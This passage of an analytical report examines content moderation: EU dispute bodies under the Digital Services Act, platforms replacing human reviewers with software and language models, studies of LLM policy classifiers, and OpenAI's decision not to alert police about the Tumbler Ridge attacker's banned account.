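Platforms supplied the content least often in cases about suspended accounts. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they could not find the content. Some cases may have a better explanation, because a company can suspend an account for suspicious behaviour without relying on any one post. But it would then need to send evidence of the behaviour, and the Centre sometimes received the text of the user's profile instead.

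Default decisions probably also explain why, in Maynard's tally, 85.5% of the disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. Maynard suggests that the stronger cases may be the ones that reach this stage, or that platforms judge themselves too generously. But if the Centre counted its defaults as losses for the platform, its own rate would rise from 59% to 88%, and most of those losses would show only that the platform had sent nothing.

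A decision by the Centre against a platform does not guarantee that the platform will act. Three civil society groups brought the Centre more than 1,000 cases about posts that platforms had left up, and it sided with them in 68%. The Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then acted. In March 2026 another organisation submitted hundreds of racist posts about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre found against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the posts stayed up.

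If these decisions were binding, a platform might have to follow contradictory interpretations of its own policy, because users can choose among several bodies and two of them might read the same rule differently. That risk justifies refusing a doubtful decision with an explanation, but not failing to respond at all, as platforms did in many of the groups' cases.

### The Commission's case against Meta

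In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeals procedure broke the Act. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission objected that users could not add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. This is a serious defect in a procedure meant to correct misunderstandings. The Czech photographer, for example, would want to point out the blurring, and the artist who posted the wampum belt would want to say what its title quoted.

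Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its reporting and appeals tools since the Act took effect. After a preliminary finding, a company can answer the objections or offer changes before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Such cases move slowly. Of the 15 investigations under the Act that the consultancy KPMG counted by January 2026, five had reached preliminary findings and three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. KPMG also found that 43% of the platforms' yearly audit reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. People who never hear of a decision are unlikely to contest it. During 2026 the Commission, national regulators, platforms and dispute bodies have been discussing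 common standards for disputes, which may help with the missing content.

### Individual review or oversight of the system

The Act's complaint procedure resembles a court system, with reasons, an appeal and an outside tribunal. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that this is the wrong model. Douek sees moderation as closer to mass administration, where the decisions that matter most come before any individual case. Lawmakers instead picture it as a long series of rulings on individual posts and conclude that users need better appeals. A review in Jotwell summarizes Douek's proposal as learning from administrative law instead of from judges.

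On the invented platform described at the start, for example, lowering the removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 caused 12,000 more wrongful removals a day. A complaints department would receive these as thousands of separate mistakes and might correct each one that a user disputed, but nobody there could question the threshold itself or a decision to employ one Maltese reviewer. Douek therefore wants regulation aimed at these earlier choices. Such a rule might separate the staff who enforce policies from those who lobby governments, as the Oversight Board recommended for cross-check.

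Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that the "standard picture" Douek attacks was only about five years old. Klonick also objected that sorting things into systemic and not systemic falls short of systems thinking, which has to consider "both the ocean and the wave".

Another objection is that a more accurate classifier next year will not restore the customers, contacts and years of photographs that someone may lose with an account. Each of TikTok's 7.1 million reversals in six months changed the outcome for somebody, even though the total may be a poor measure of its error rate. Overseers who looked only at averages could also accept a small, steady number of mistakes that always affected the same people.

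Complaints can also show regulators where a system is failing. The Irish media regulator passed dozens of user complaints to the Commission for its investigation of Meta. The Slovak group digiQ took posts attacking Roma, migrants and other minorities to Appeals Centre Europe, which found violations in 84% of the cases it could review. Most of the posts were in Slovak and had either got past the platforms' filters or gone unassessed. digiQ picked the posts, so the 84% does not measure how much Slovak hate speech platforms miss, but it is a good reason to test their Slovak classifiers. The Centre sent examples from digiQ and two other groups to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the body of national regulators, for the Board's second report on systemic risks.

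Complaints are, however, a badly skewed measure of where moderation fails. Belgium sent the Centre more eligible disputes per head than any other country, and Slovakia came fifth. Two of the three groups that brought the Centre so many hate speech cases are based in these two countries, which probably explains the ranking more than the quality of moderation in either country does. A language community with no such group may have worse moderation and still hardly appear in the figures.

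Besides regulating complaints, the Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks and to undergo yearly audits, so it already contains some of what Douek asks for. However, these requirements are only weakly linked to the complaints process. Article 20 obliges a platform to reverse the decision a user disputes, but not to fix whatever caused it. A company could therefore comply while repeatedly making and reversing the same mistake, much as Meta granted 210 appeals over the Colombian cartoon while its software kept removing copies.

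A high reversal rate for one rule in one language could instead trigger a random audit like the one the Oversight Board proposed after the breast cancer case. Even checking 1,000 removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages every six months, at five minutes a post, would take only 2,000 hours, the work of about two full-time employees.

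## What happened when platforms withdrew human reviewers in 2020 and 2026

The European rule on complaints lets companies decide how many people check posts before removal, and some have cut the number sharply. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home and relied more on software. In 2026, Meta began replacing reviewers with language models as a deliberate policy.

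### YouTube's removals in spring 2020

YouTube normally has people check many of the videos its software flags, and in an ordinary quarter they clear millions of them, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With far fewer reviewers, YouTube let the software remove videos that nobody had checked. The alternative was to let the software act only on what the remaining staff could check, which would have left more forbidden videos up. YouTube accepted lower accuracy in areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled and included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

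April to June 2020 was the first full quarter under this arrangement. Tubefilter (2020) gives the number of removals, and The Verge gives the appeals and reinstatements. The last three rows follow from those numbers.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
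| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 |
| Reinstatements per 100 appeals | 25 | 49 |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 6.7 | 14 |

Owners appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. If 6.1 million of the removals led to the same number of appeals and reinstatements as in the first quarter, the other 5.3 million led to 159,000 appeals and 119,000 reinstatements, a success rate of 75%.

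Even so, only 14 in 1,000 removals ended in reinstatement. The share of mistakes was probably higher, because many owners had little reason to appeal. YouTube gave no strikes for unreviewed removals unless it was very confident of the violation, and 42% of the removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). If unappealed removals had been mistakes as often as appealed ones, YouTube would have wrongly removed 5.6 million videos, rather than the 160,000 it reinstated. That estimate is surely too high, since people with good cases are more likely to appeal. But reviewers were no longer checking many flagged videos that they would normally have cleared, so the true number could well be in the millions.

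The comparison between the quarters has other weaknesses. YouTube put extra staff on appeals, and some of the reinstatements came from appeals filed in an earlier quarter. Lockdowns probably also changed what people uploaded. Most importantly, YouTube lowered its standard for removal just as it lost its reviewers. If it had instead limited what its software could remove, the same shortage would have led to fewer removals and more forbidden videos left up. The figures therefore reflect how YouTube chose to treat unreviewed videos as much as the loss of reviewers.

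In September 2020 YouTube brought more reviewers back. The Financial Times, quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), reported that the software had been overzealous while part of the review team of 10,000 was offline. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the newspaper that the company had relied on machines that "couldn't be as precise as humans". According to YouGov, he also said that computers lack people's understanding of cultural context and nuance.

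### Where Facebook's enforcement fell

Guy Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice-president for integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that, with fewer reviewers, the company had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. He explained that reviewers in these areas also help improve the software that finds identical and near-identical copies. Without them, the platform can therefore miss the copies as well as the original.

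Facebook acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury in the second quarter of 2020, 46% fewer than the 1.7 million in the first, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). But the number had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, and reviewers were still working for most of the first quarter, so something else must have caused much of the earlier drop. Meta later revised some of its figures for this category, according to its *Corrections and adjustments* page.

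Over the same two quarters, Facebook's actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Rosen attributed this to wider automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese and to better detection in English, some of which dated from the first quarter. The increase may include many wrongful removals, so it does not show that software did the reviewers' job well. It is also unclear whether users saw less hate speech, because Facebook's first published global estimate of how often they saw it covers the following quarter. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) put that estimate at 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views.

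Facebook often could not offer appeals in this quarter, so a reinstatement rate like YouTube's would be a poor measure of its mistakes. Users could still record that they disagreed, and Facebook looked at many of these cases and restored some posts. Facebook also stopped estimating how many views went to nudity and graphic violence, because it gave priority to removing harmful posts. The shortage of reviewers thus deprived Facebook of much of the information it normally used to find its mistakes.

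### Meta's shift to language models

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States since loosening its filters that January. SMEX, a digital rights group, objected that this was partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. A company that removes 100 posts, 10 of them wrongly, can halve its mistakes by removing only 50, 5 of them wrongly. Social Media Today found that Meta's proactive enforcement against bullying and harassment, which acts on posts before any user reports them, fell 20%. That drop could not halve the mistakes by itself, but the figure covers only one policy area.

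Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure because removing less content does not in itself improve it. The Oversight Board had been asking for error rates since 2021, and Meta published its first global precision figures in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Wrongful removals on Instagram may therefore have fallen from almost 13% of removals to about 8% while language models took over much of the review.

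This is the best public evidence in Meta's favour because it covers real decisions rather than a test. But precision doesn't count violations that stayed up, and a single figure for each platform can't show how Meta treated posts that fall under an exception.

Meta also credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. This drop is harder to interpret because Meta had announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was also starting to use AI to measure such views. If similar models remove the nudity and measure what is left, they may miss the same pictures both times.

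In March 2026 Meta said it would gradually reduce its use of outside vendors for content review, which include Accenture (Bloomberg Law, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026), Meta reported that its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. The systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and promises to deploy a system only after it has consistently done better than existing methods.

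By June, language models had taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). These figures are shares of tasks, so the headline of Hutchinson's article is wrong to describe the plan as replacing 90% of review staff. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that this was the reason and said that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

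The average gain is much smaller than the one Meta reported for sexual solicitation. If solicitation and similar areas had produced a fifth of all mistakes, a hypothetical share, cutting those by 60% would have reduced total mistakes by 12%, leaving almost no improvement elsewhere. Meta's figures may come from different tests, but if they are comparable, some other areas must have improved by less than 13% or become worse. Meta chose to highlight solicitation, scams and impersonation, where a post is less likely to qualify for an exception than in hate speech or graphic news footage.

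Meta also changed models during the rollout, telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. A good test result for one model does not guarantee a good result for the other. In November, Meta described the 13% and 10% figures as its latest results, although it had already given them in June.

### What Meta's employees described

An insider had told the Financial Times that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that such a fast rollout had too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November 2026 other employees gave the Guardian a similar account, which Harrison Dupré relays. They described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and AI systems that miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem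 and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it much harder to get help with a nuanced case.

These accounts come from a few unnamed people, so they can't show how common the mistakes are. But a model can't pass difficult posts to specialists whose teams have been disbanded.

Repro Uncensored, an outside group, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the group can count only the cases it learns about, and more people may now know to contact it. Meta denied political bias and said that users could appeal.

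### How exceptions can fare worse while the average improves

Meta's test results and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. In the invented example below, 2% of a million posts depend on context or an exception. The model is slightly better than people on ordinary posts and much worse on that 2%.

| | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 980,000 | 39,200 (4%) | 29,400 (3%) |
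| Posts that depend on context | 20,000 | 4,000 (20%) | 8,000 (40%) |
| All posts | 1,000,000 | 43,200 | 37,400 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on posts that depend on context. Employees who handle disputed cases would mostly see those posts and might conclude that the whole system was failing, while engineers who looked only at the total would think it was working. To settle the matter, Meta would have to publish separate error rates for posts that fall under exceptions.

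Using one model for everything also makes its mistakes more uniform. Suppose 100 people post the same hateful slogan in order to condemn it, and each human reviewer has a 60% chance of recognising the exception. About 60 posts stay up. If the other 40 users appeal to different reviewers whose mistakes are independent, about 24 more posts return. A model given the same post 100 times will probably make the same decision each time, and an appeal to it will probably fail. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) notes the Oversight Board's concern about systematic errors that affect millions of decisions. But engineers who find such an error can correct it for everyone at once, which is much harder with thousands of reviewers.

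A model may also recognise the context and still make the wrong decision. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested AI moderation systems on slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group, the kind of speech in the five posts that Meta wrongly removed. Systems that identified reclaimed use reasonably well on average still tended to treat it as hateful or toxic. One safety model, WildGuard, almost never recognised reclaimed use, but its accuracy was still 37% because it labelled the derogatory posts correctly. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so this was a hard test.

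### Models that take the policy as input

An older classifier learns only from reviewers' decisions, so when a rule changes, reviewers have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain it. A large language model can take the policy text and the post as input, decide whether the post breaks a rule, and cite the passage it used. This lets policy staff change a rule by editing the text.

This could remove some of the reasons for giving at-scale reviewers simplified rules. *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small model of this type, explains that one reason is consistency. Another is the length of the full policies. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy and 3,014 in that of Bluesky, a smaller social network. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need an hour and three-quarters to read Meta's policy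 once, while a model can process all of it for every post.

A model given the full policy would have had a good chance of allowing the breast cancer photographs, because their title stated their purpose. It could not have told from the post alone whether a celebrity had agreed to promote a gambling game. A model that followed the rules would still have removed the Sri Lankan union's request for medicines. Meta's models also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, so they may repeat some of the reviewers' mistakes regardless of the policy text.

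Smaller platforms can use this approach without training their own model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models released in October 2025 that label text according to any policy the user supplies and write out their reasoning. The chat platform Discord was among the companies that gave early feedback. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that, on an internal OpenAI test involving several policies, the larger of the two models was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much bigger model. Both scores are low, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

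Reasoning about every post also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI recommends that simple filters send only selected posts to the reasoning model, TechInformed reports. An older classifier may therefore still decide which posts reach the reasoning model, and a violation that the classifier confidently misses never gets there. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) examines hallucinated reasoning, among other problems, so a platform can't assume that the model's stated reason produced its decision.

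### Tests on posts from Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues tested several models on 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers independently labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

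The improvement is less clear when counted in posts. The researchers judged 27 of the 1,000 posts unsafe. Bluesky's system found about three of these and flagged no permitted posts. Gemini found about 18 but wrongly flagged about 15 others. At that rate, a platform with 10 million posts a day would wrongly flag about 150,000 of them. Such a model could help choose posts for people to check, but it would be a poor choice for removing posts automatically. The rates are imprecise because the sample contained so few unsafe posts.

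The models did better when given more of the policy. Given only the labels' names and short definitions, they flagged far more posts than people did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers used the rules of Hive instead, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, scored 0.14, while the general model it was built on scored 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when given the full policy, so a model trained for safety in general may be bad at following a particular platform's rules.

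Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts cost at most $49, or 1.2 cents each. The Nairobi reviewers said they earned $2.20 an hour. At that rate, a person who makes 50 decisions an hour would cost 4.4 cents per decision in wages alone. Automation could therefore save a large platform a lot of money even where it pays reviewers very little.

The study did not compare the models with professional reviewers, but *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) did, for brand safety (keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content). Professionals had higher F1 scores than every model in every category. Meta reports the opposite, but the tests are more than a year old, the models have improved, and advertisers' standards differ from a platform's rules, so the result is weak evidence against Meta's claim about its current models. However, the paper found the human advantage greatest in nuanced cases, which fits the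 employees' complaints.

Some tests leave out the most difficult conflicts. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests models on how rules interact, for example when one rule overrides another. It excludes cases in which the answer depended on guesses about intent or audience, or on a policy ambiguity that experts could not resolve. This was reasonable because a fair test needs correct answers, but platforms still have to handle such posts.

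### When the rules support both decisions

Saying that a classifier conflicts with a policy assumes that the policy gives a correct answer. Michael O'Herlihy and Rosa Català of Reddit studied cases where it does not. They used one language model to audit more than 193,000 decisions that another model had made about Reddit posts. The auditing model received the post, the rules and the decision. It had to cite a rule, check whether the opposite decision was also defensible, and then judge whether the decision followed from the rules.

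*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) compared a model's decisions with those of human moderators in a random sample and found an F1 score of 45.7%. Yet the audit rated 92.3% of the model's decisions as defensible. About 80% of the model's decisions to leave up posts that moderators had removed were defensible.

These figures make the contrast look larger than it is. The 92.3% includes correct decisions to leave harmless posts alone, which F1 excludes. "Defensible" also covers any decision that ambiguous rules could reasonably support. A moderator may have had a good reason for a removal that the written rules did not mention. The auditor was also a language model and could have made the same misreadings as the first model.

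In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers audited the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of one community's rules that differed in specificity. With more specific rules, the share of decisions for which the opposite was also defensible fell by 10.8 percentage points. The posts and decisions stayed the same, so the wording must have caused the drop. Unclear rules therefore caused some of the disagreements that a platform might otherwise count as the model's mistakes.

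Detailed rules do not remove all such disagreements. In the Bluesky study, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually reached the same decision under the full policy. When they disagreed, they often relied on different parts of it. For some posts, Gemma cited the definition of "rude" and applied the label, while Qwen cited the exceptions and classified them as safe. About 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model.

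Language models can turn some policy-classifier conflicts into disputes over interpretation. A reviewer who knows the policy can correct an older classifier that misses an exception. But if two models disagree about whether an exception outweighs a definition, an at-scale reviewer's opinion settles only that post. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide what it means, and can then add the answer to the text for future cases. This could be an improvement, because the disputed passage is easier to find than in the wampum belt case, where reviewers left no reasons.

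O'Herlihy and Català propose using the audits to decide what to automate. Software would act alone on a group of decisions only if at least 90% were defensible and the opposite decision was defensible in at most 15%. People would handle the rest. This rule would have automated 78.6% of past decisions and reduced the risk of indefensible decisions by 64.9%. The researchers found the model's confidence in its final answer much less useful because it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the model reversed its decision. A threshold based on that confidence would send few of the doubtful posts to reviewers.

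*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects that models learn from past language while the meanings of words keep changing, and that better rules can't solve this problem. A platform can reduce it by adding a new code word to its policy without retraining the model, but a person usually has to notice the new meaning first. A platform that has dismissed most of the reviewers who saw such posts every day may take longer to notice.

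### The Oversight Board's consultation

Other companies have made similar changes or are preparing for them. TikTok cited greater use of AI when it cut moderation jobs in London in 2025. Reddit had not put O'Herlihy and Català's system into live use when their paper appeared.

The Oversight Board supports the use of language models in principle. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language and might not keep up with sudden crises. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

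On 1 October the Board asked for public comments to help it write guidance for the whole industry. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks:

- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- how platforms should route posts and decide which ones to escalate to people
- how models can take account of context without bias or invented facts
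- how well they handle images, audio, video and languages with little training data
- what platforms should tell users, and how appeals should work
- how to test and audit these systems

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will draw on that access in the guidance. This should let it ask about error rates for exceptions, which are not visible in Meta's public averages. But confidentiality may keep it from publishing the numbers others would need to check its conclusions.

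CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against antisemitism online, submitted a comment about coded language. One example is an AI-made Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. Some users write the emoji instead of "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A model that doesn't account for this may not flag the text as hateful, but one that treats every use of the emoji as a violation will remove posts about children's lunches. CyberWell also asked for consistent enforcement against large accounts that repeatedly spread hate, some of which cross-check may have protected in the past.

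## Review queues at AI developers and the Tumbler Ridge case

Companies that build language models also have to review how people use them. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Its employees had debated whether to alert the police, and its leaders had decided against it.

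### How OpenAI handles a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, describes how the company deals with users who may be planning violence:

1. ChatGPT decides how to answer. OpenAI trains it to refuse requests that could help someone plan an attack, but to discuss violence in history or the news without giving operational detail.
2. Automated systems look for signs of a violation. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that matches known material.
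3. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it.
4. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the person from opening another. The user can appeal.
5. A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
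6. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Steps 2 to 5 closely resemble Meta's tiers. Step 1 has no equivalent on a social network, because the platform does not write replies to its users. OpenAI has written principles for how its models should behave, but the model applies them within seconds, through what it learned in training and without a reviewer. People read flagged conversations only after ChatGPT has answered.

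OpenAI also applies a much stricter standard to calling the police than to closing an account. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes a 2025 company post that limited police referrals to "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The post described a small team that could ban accounts. OpenAI handled conversations about self-harm separately and directed those users to support. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, it can also notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact.

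OpenAI does not say in its description how many conversations its systems flag, how many people review them or how long a case waits. Outsiders therefore can't work out how heavily loaded this queue is, though they partly can for Meta's.

### The decision in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages indicated possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police.

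OpenAI's vice-president for global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account for a violation but did not refer it because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

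Eight months later, the user killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. Five of the dead were children aged 11 to 13, and 27 other people were wounded, according to the B.C. government (2026). OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for recognising returning banned users had missed.

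Public accounts differ on how united the reviewers were. The Journal's sources said some employees wanted to alert the police. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the review team recommended a referral and company leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that allegation. OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations, so the public can't judge whether the company applied its threshold correctly.

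### An alarm against a written threshold

The classifier flagged the account, and the company agreed that the user had broken its rules, so there was no policy-classifier conflict over the ban. The conflict was over whether to tell the police. The classifier's flag and the judgement of some reviewers were reasons to do so, while the written threshold, as OpenAI's leaders applied it, was a reason not to.

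Most of the wrongful removals at Meta lasted because nobody with enough authority looked at the posts. At OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge case did reach leaders who could have made an exception to the rule, as Meta's policy staff did for the Sri Lankan medicine requests, but they chose to follow it.

The employees may also have disagreed about what the rule meant. "Credible" and "imminent" leave a lot to judgement, and a reviewer who wanted to call the police may have believed the conversations met both conditions. The threshold would then have supported either decision, like the ambiguous Reddit rules that O'Herlihy and Català studied.

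If "imminent" means within hours or days, though, OpenAI probably read its rule correctly. US prosecutors have charged a man with conspiring in the attack, and allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations in private messages from November 2025, five months after the ban. By that definition, even someone who knew in June that the attack would happen the following February would have had to conclude that it was not imminent. The requirement suits emergencies in which officers must reach a house that night, but it is poorly suited to a slowly growing danger that police and doctors have months to address.

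The criteria as O'Leary worded them had another gap, because they required the user to be planning something and dangerous people may not describe a plan to a chatbot. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible for this reason, and reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time.

### Privacy and false alarms

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. These are serious reasons for a high threshold for contacting the police. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many of them write about violence because they are working on a novel, frightened by the news or angry with someone they will never harm. A few will want help with violent thoughts, and they may stop asking for it if they expect to be reported to the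 police.

Attacks are also so rare that even good reviewers would mostly report harmless people. Suppose, hypothetically, that specialists examine 10,000 worrying users a year and 10 of them later attack someone.

| Threshold | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports about a future attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 10 | 500 | 1.6% |
| High | 3 of 10 | 20 | 13% |

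The low threshold leads to reports on five more attackers and 480 more harmless people, or 96 harmless people for each additional attacker. If police can stop only one in four reported attackers, 384 more harmless people are reported for each additional attack prevented.

Many people would accept that tradeoff if a report led to a polite visit from someone trained in mental health, but it is harder to accept if armed officers arrive at the home of a person in crisis. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends on how police respond, which OpenAI does not control and which varies between countries.

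### What the threshold left out

The reviewers in California knew only what the user had told ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal, local police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The conversations and the visits might have seemed alarming enough together, even if neither did alone. This is the best argument for a lower reporting threshold, because it means a company should sometimes report a case it can't assess by itself.

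Whether a report would have prevented the attack is much less certain. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Police had already responded to this person repeatedly and had returned the guns to their lawful owner. A report in June might have changed how they handled the guns or led to closer supervision, or police might have filed it without acting on it. It is also disputed whether one of the returned guns was used in the attack.

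The ban did little to reduce the danger. On a social network, removing a post ends most of the harm because people can no longer see it. Closing a ChatGPT account stops one person from using one account, and it also stops the company from seeing what that person writes. OpenAI lost track of the user until after the attack. Because it had banned the user without a referral, nobody outside the company knew there was anything to watch for.

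A lower reporting threshold would send more cases into the queues at police forces, which also have limited staff. An RCMP officer who gets 500 reports a year from one company, nearly all about harmless people, will soon give each one less attention. It would help if OpenAI stated how urgent each report is. It could ask for an immediate response to a few and mark the rest as background information for officers who may already know the person.

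### Changes to the rule after the attack

O'Leary told Solomon that under the revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Its published test is still an "imminent and credible" risk, and the main change is the evidence reviewers need to decide that a case meets it.

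The letter says that OpenAI brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of this work began before the attack. A company that loosens such a rule still has old cases it decided under the stricter one. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to past bans before February, it might have found this account again. Meta left a similar gap when it extended its exception for hostage videos only to new posts, though the stakes were lower.

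Solomon seems to have noticed this problem. Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that after meeting OpenAI's leaders in February, he complained that they had presented no substantial new safety measures. In March he asked for a review of the past year's cases. Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to reassess whether the RCMP should see each message it had flagged. This would be a large job, but reviewers could start with the much smaller group of accounts OpenAI had banned for violence.

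### Should the law set the threshold?

OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it and judged whether it had worked. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, as saying cases like Tumbler Ridge expose the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. The B.C. government has called for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies. In September the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026).

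American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse between January and June 2026, about 700 a day. Reporting at that volume is possible partly because the material is illegal and software can recognise known images. A conversation about shooting people is usually legal, and the danger depends on what its author will do months later. A legal duty to report such conversations would also need a threshold, and a company that could be penalised for failing to report, but not for false alarms, would probably report far too much.

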